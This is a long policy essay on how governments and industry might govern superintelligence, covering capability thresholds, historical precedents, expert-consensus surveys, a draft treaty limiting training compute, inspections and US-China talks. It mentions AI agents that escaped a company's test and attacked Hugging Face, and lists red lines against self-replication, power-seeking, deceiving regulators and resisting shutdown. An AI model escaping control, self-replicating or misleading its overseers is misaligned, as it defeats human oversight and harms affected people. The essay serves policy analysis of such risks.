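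At the end of November, OpenAI went further with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a 1-in-8 chance has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor the model reliably.

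The proposal doesn't say who would decide. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an industry standards body in early 2027. If that body decided, each company would judge rivals whose next models it might want to stop, under rules it would soon have to satisfy itself. The companies would be well informed, but they would share an interest in making the rules easy to satisfy.

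### Asilomar and the gene-edited twins

Biologists have tried to hold back their own research before. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume. Most supported a closing statement that let the majority of experiments proceed, with stronger containment for the riskier ones, and postponed the most dangerous. The few prominent scientists who objected could not veto it.

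The meeting worked partly because it did not try to settle whether the whole field was safe. Scientists could start with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and they relaxed the rules later as they learned from the results. Another reason was that the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw money from a laboratory that ignored them. Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, but few worked in the field in the 1970s.

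The public had almost no part in the decision, and their absence soon caused trouble. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory and imposed a temporary moratorium on the riskier experiments. A board of local residents spent months questioning scientists, then recommended that the work proceed with some extra safeguards, which the city made law in 1977. The residents reached a sensible decision without becoming biologists, but the process took far longer than an opinion poll would have.

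The scientists who organised the 2015 international summit on human gene editing wanted the public involved from the start. Their closing statement called it irresponsible to create a pregnancy from edited embryos until the safety problems had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. These two conditions are very close to those in the Statement on Superintelligence. The organisers also left others to work out how to measure the consensus and who would announce it.

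In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, with no consensus to support him and no inspector to stop him. The summit had no legal authority, and the relevant Chinese rules carried no clear criminal penalty. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

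The condition had also weakened before then. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences and of Medicine set out strict criteria under which clinical trials could go ahead, and it did not include broad societal consensus. If no institution is responsible for a condition, another group of experts can quietly replace that condition with its own criteria.

A rule on AI would be harder to defy in secret, because a frontier training run is harder to hide than He Jiankui's small team and clinic were. But AI companies pay for their own research, so no government funder has the power over them that the National Institutes of Health had over biologists. The financial rewards are also much greater than in biology. A prohibition would therefore need inspectors and penalties from the start. Asilomar's gradual approach may not work at all for superintelligence if, as supporters of a prohibition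 fear, researchers cannot learn how it would behave by studying a weaker version.

### Would an existing survey show a consensus?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked to imagine that AI could outperform people at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term result would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. On a separate question, about 51% gave at least a 10% chance that people's failure to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

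Suppose a regulator allowed development if experts agreed that the chance of disaster was below 10%. No other industry would call that safe, but the survey provides figures for that level.

| Claim | Share who agree | Consensus at 60%? | At 80%? | At 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of an extremely bad result is below 10% | 62% | Yes | No | No |
| The chance of an extremely bad result is at least 10% | 38% | No | No | No |
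| The chance of disaster from a failure of control is below 10% | 49% | No | No | No |

At a threshold of 80% or 95%, none of the claims in the survey reaches consensus. Development would therefore be blocked under a law that required a consensus on safety first, but allowed under a law that required a consensus on danger before banning it. The law's default matters more than the choice between 80% and 95%. At 60%, the outcome depends on which question the regulator asks, so a company and a campaign group could each commission an honest survey and get the answer it wanted.

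The survey is also weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. About 2,800 people answered, roughly 15% of those the researchers contacted. Across everyone contacted, the share who agreed with the first claim could be anywhere from 9%, if no non-respondents agreed, to 94%, if all of them did. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but a law that depended on a few percentage points would need a survey with a much higher response rate. It would also need a newer one, because this survey is three years old and predates the incidents of 2026.

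### Can a few dissenters block progress for ever?

Opponents of a prohibition worry that some scientists will never agree that superintelligence is safe. If a 40-member panel, the size of the UN's, needed 95% agreement, 38 members would have to vote in favour. Any three could block the decision, so whoever appointed the panel could guarantee a refusal by choosing three scientists who would never agree. Even if 90% of all qualified scientists agreed, a panel drawn at random from all of them would have only a 22% chance of reaching 38 votes. With a threshold of 80%, or 32 votes, the chance would be 98%.

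Supporters can reply that serious disagreement among informed people about human extinction is a good reason to wait. That is convincing if a third of the panel objects, but less so if only two or three members do and they cannot explain what would satisfy them. The regulator could ask each dissenter to name a result that would change their mind, pay for the experiment if it is safe, and hold another vote after a fixed period. An 80% supermajority would then prevent a handful of people from blocking the decision indefinitely, but still require much more agreement than the 2023 survey found.

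The rule would also change who benefits from doubt. Tobacco companies spent decades exaggerating scientific uncertainty because they could keep selling cigarettes until others proved harm. Under a prohibition, uncertainty would help the people who want development to stop, so a panel would have to be as suspicious of their funding as of the industry's.

### Experts who work for developers

Employment could distort the result too. Suppose a regulator requires 80% of experts to agree that a plan is safe, and surveys 1,000 of them, including 300 who work for AI developers. If 90% of the employees and 70% of the others consider the plan safe, overall agreement is 76% and the plan fails. If 500 of the 1,000 were employees, the same rates within each group would produce 80% agreement and the plan would pass. The regulator should therefore report the two groups separately and require a consensus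 among the independent experts.

Independence is hard to establish, however. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. A separate issue is that Bengio, who co-chairs that panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, also signed the Statement and has proposed his own alternative to building agents. This doesn't make his scientific judgement wrong, but a company that lost a decision would raise it as an objection.

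If the regulator excluded everyone with an opinion or a connection, it would lose most of the people who understand the technology. Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses, who often work for one side. They let these witnesses give evidence but leave the verdict to a judge or jury. A panel could likewise question the developers' scientists at length without giving them a vote.

Governments may also reject a panel because they did not choose it. The Inquirer reports that the United States objected to the "nontransparent" selection of the UN panel and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The UN Secretary-General replied that three international agencies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel drew these objections even though it cannot bind any country, so a body with power over AI development would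 face much stronger ones.

### What the public has to decide

Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special authority to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 chance is worth taking for faster cures. OpenAI made a similar point in November, when it said that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question that "society must answer". A legislature could separate the two questions by setting the acceptable risk first and then asking scientists whether the developer's evidence shows that the risk is within that limit.

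The Statement's second condition, public buy-in, is meant to give people this choice, but polls are a poor way to measure it. The poll released with the Statement shows how many Americans wanted to wait for scientists to agree, but not how many of them would accept superintelligence once scientists did. In 2023 polling that Miotti cites, 74% wanted policy to prevent AI from reaching "superhuman capabilities", with no mention of scientists.

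The public might also refuse after scientists have agreed. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 88% of members of a large American scientific association thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, but only 37% of the public did. That would meet an 80% threshold for scientific consensus, though not a 95% one, without public buy-in. Under the Statement's rule, a similar split over superintelligence would keep the prohibition in place. People may have reasons to refuse even a safe technology, such as the loss of their jobs or the power it would give its owners, though some scientists would find the refusal irrational.

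A better test of public consent would give people time to hear the evidence. In 2016 Ireland chose 99 citizens, broadly representative of the electorate, to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends and recommended ending the ban. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed. A similar assembly on AI could question the developer, the licensing body and the dissenting scientists before a legislature or the voters decided. But this process would give consent for only one country, while a superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger all of them.

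## How could countries hold the same line?

If every American developer stopped at a capability threshold tomorrow, Scher and colleagues at MIRI think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. The danger would then come from a country where the rule did not apply, and the countries that had stopped would have less influence over what happened next.

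A national threshold can still work if it delays a model for less time than the country's lead. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. American companies with a six-month lead would still be ahead after a legal hold of that length, or even of three months, but not after a ten-year prohibition. One country can therefore run a licensing system with short holds, but it can't prevent superintelligence by stopping on its own.

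National rules also reduce dangers that start within a country. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an American company's test, so an American rule on testing might have prevented the attack regardless of what Chinese developers did. Stopping the leading developer may also slow those behind it, because some of them train their models on the outputs of better models.

### A draft treaty

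Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty in 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing models. The treaty limits computing power because no one can predict a model's capabilities before training, though its drafters would prefer to limit capabilities. It counts AI chips in proportion to their speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

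| Rule | Figure | Why the drafters chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train a new model above this | 10²⁴ FLOP | It is slightly below the training compute of strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They expect models below it to be safe with the methods of the time, and it leaves a margin for better ones. |
| Nobody may modify an existing model with more than this | 10²³ FLOP | Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a treaty can only prevent large changes. |
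| Training above this needs approval | 10²² FLOP | Models of this size had seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not reach it by accident. |
| Larger groups of chips must be in monitored facilities | 16 H100s | They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a lower limit. |

At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This chip allowance is less suited to enforcing the limit on modifying existing models, because a group could reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days with chips it was allowed to keep unmonitored. The drafters consider lowering the allowance to eight chips, which would double the time.

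Under the treaty, each member country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters of AI chips, move them into declared facilities and register them with a new technical body. The country would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. To stop people from splitting a cluster on paper, the treaty would count machines as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for nuclear material.

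Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. In an emergency, its head could change the limits for 30 days, after which both countries would have to agree.

### Restricting research

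Because efficiency gains would weaken these limits on computing power, the treaty also restricts research on better training methods for general AI, on training across scattered clusters, and on more efficient chips and ways to make them. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the research it bans. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing former AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because so few people are involved. They counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models and, allowing for companies that don't publish contributor lists, estimated that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic AI skills. Governments could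 keep in touch with 5,000 people, but the crucial idea might also come from a doctoral student nobody was monitoring.

In the United States, a ban on publishing would probably end up in court. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law it relied on was constitutional.

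### Inspections and responses to violations

Inspectors would have to tell whether chips were running an existing model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. They could use cameras and power meters, and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If they still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that securely monitor their own use might take two to five years to develop.

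The drafters assumed that the models of 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors would not need to know what people were using them for. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that assumption doubtful for the models of 2026. Inspectors might now have to check what work models are doing, which the drafters expected to be much harder and more invasive.

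A country that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's governing council would have to approve each one by consensus, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it.

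A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, which the drafters thought too slow for AI. The council could then require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

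The drafters argue that an explicit threat deters violations better than an implied one. But the veto makes the threat more dangerous, because a country that couldn't get an inspection would have to either accept a possible violation or act without proof. If the suspected country had nuclear weapons, few governments would rely on its promise not to retaliate.

The treaty sets no date for ending the halt. The drafters suggest waiting until alignment researchers have had years of success, there is an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. A cautious project under global monitoring could then proceed. The drafters think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

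### Offering chips in return for a slowdown

Dario Amodei's September essay combined pressure on China with an offer. As the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes it, Amodei wants export controls on chips, action against companies that copy American models through their answers, and tighter security at American laboratories. He also proposes a deal with China that would:

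- ban dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons;
- require tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment before a model's release;
- set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
- let the two countries pause AI development together if the risks became too high.

The institute argues that the export controls give China a reason to reject the speed limit. China has fewer advanced chips, so its best chance of catching up is to find better algorithms, perhaps with the help of AI. If it accepted the speed limit while the controls remained, it would give up that chance and could stay behind permanently.

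| American policy | China's access to chips | AI-driven research in China | Likely Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls alone | Restricted | Unrestricted | Race to find algorithms that need fewer chips |
| Export controls and a speed limit | Restricted | Restricted | Refuse, because competing without a deal is better |
| Chips in exchange for a speed limit | Equal to America's | Restricted | Possibly accept, because neither country could pull far ahead |

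The institute therefore wants the United States to offer China equal access to the world's chips if China agrees to ban recursive self-improvement. Until then, it wants the United States to keep its controls, because they give it something to trade. The institute accepts that Chinese models could catch up or even take the lead. It compares the deal to the Cold War treaties that left the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal arsenals, which both could accept because neither would dominate the other.

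If China received a million advanced chips under a deal and then abandoned it, the United States could not take the chips back. It could reduce this risk by delivering them in instalments, after successful inspections, to data centres that inspectors already monitored. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, China would lose much of the benefit if the deliveries stopped.

The offer would also be worth less if China could do without American chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence. He attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. If it is that far behind, access to the best chips would still be valuable.

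American policy is moving towards tighter controls. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on 16 November requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies using them in data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Beijing threatened countermeasures. President Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but that would keep China behind, giving it little reason to accept a limit on how fast it develops AI.

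The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also recommends stronger controls to give the United States more time and leverage. It wants the government to build a fully verifiable data centre and fund research on verification, both of which would be useful for a deal with China.

### Shared red lines

A less ambitious agreement would name a few things that no AI system may do. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed red lines against systems that:

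- copy or improve themselves without human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase their own power;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious losses;
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines.

In September 2025 Maria Ressa announced a similar appeal at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers left the final list to negotiators, but their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, self-replication and systems that people cannot shut down.

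The Beijing list overlaps heavily with the precursors in the Sanders–Casar bill, so there is some agreement across countries about which abilities are dangerous. But the scientists did not set measurable levels or say who would decide whether a model had crossed a line. Two governments could both endorse a ban on AI that "substantially" helps to design weapons but disagree about whether a particular model had broken it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on their own, but whether they crossed the red line on cyberattacks depends on how large a loss counts as serious.

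### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to report incidents to each other. They announced the dialogue and a reporting channel when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese called it the AI Dialogue. Both governments expected another exchange by the end of November.

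Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country might trigger a warning. But each government would have to make its own companies report such incidents, and both would have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. In the United States, the duty to report comes mainly from state laws, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. The White House might therefore hear of a similar attack on a Chinese company too late to warn Beijing.

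In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by then, but Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

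In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. As long as he holds that position, it rules out anything like MIRI's treaty, but not a warning system, which wouldn't limit what anyone could build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the current relationship could support.

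### Could a country hide a data centre?

The table shows how long a secret data centre would take to train a model, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed. The second column gives their rough judgement of how hard the data centre would be to find.

| Hidden H100s | Difficulty of finding them | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite hard | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
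| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

At 2025 prices, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, and with cooling and networking they would use about 1.4 megawatts. In four months, they could train a model using ten times the permitted computation. That model would probably still be weaker than the ones companies already sell, so the project would be dangerous mainly if training methods improved.

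If training became three times as efficient each year, then after about two years the 1,000 hidden chips could be used to train, in four months, a model as capable as one that would take three years today. A single discovery could have a similar effect without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2.

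The treaty therefore depends heavily on its research ban, which is also the hardest part to verify. Satellites can find a large data centre by its heat, but a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The treaty relies partly on whistleblowers to expose such work. Member countries would have to protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum. This could work well against a project with hundreds of staff, but less well against a small, loyal team.

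### The advantage of stopping last

A halt could preserve one country's lead, possibly for decades, so each country has a reason to stop last. If one country secretly kept training during the 120 days allowed for registering chips, and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, its models would handle tasks more than twice as long by the deadline.

Scher and colleagues describe a staged approach that would reduce this advantage. Countries would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s within 10 days, then those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. In 10 days, the same trend adds only about 7% to task length. They warn that staging would give countries more time to hide their smaller data centres, but those are less useful for a last-minute sprint.

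The advantage of stopping last also depends on what leaders believe. If they think a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, they would expect stopping last only to raise their country's chance of causing the disaster. If they think they could control it, they might expect it to give them power over every rival. In Shenzhen, Trump described the technology as "almost completely good", and a government that believes this has little reason to stop. Joint testing could therefore be useful long before a treaty, because each side would be more likely to believe evidence of danger that its own experts had helped produce.

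### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Nuclear safeguards show that rivals can accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence outside an AI treaty as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so four such failures would be unacceptable by their standard.

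AI is in some ways easier to inspect than nuclear technology. Many countries have uranium, but TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and two or three companies make most of the memory those chips need. Inspectors could watch a handful of factories and count the chips that leave them.

Other differences make AI harder to inspect than nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold every year. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a chip looks the same whether it is running a permitted model or training a forbidden one. A thief can also copy a model onto a hard drive and leave the original in place, so no inventory would show that anything was missing.

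Cold War negotiators began with what they could verify. The 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions. A first AI agreement could similarly cover only data centres with more than 100,000 chips, which intelligence agencies can already find. It would apply to the companies most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, though it would not stop a small secret project.
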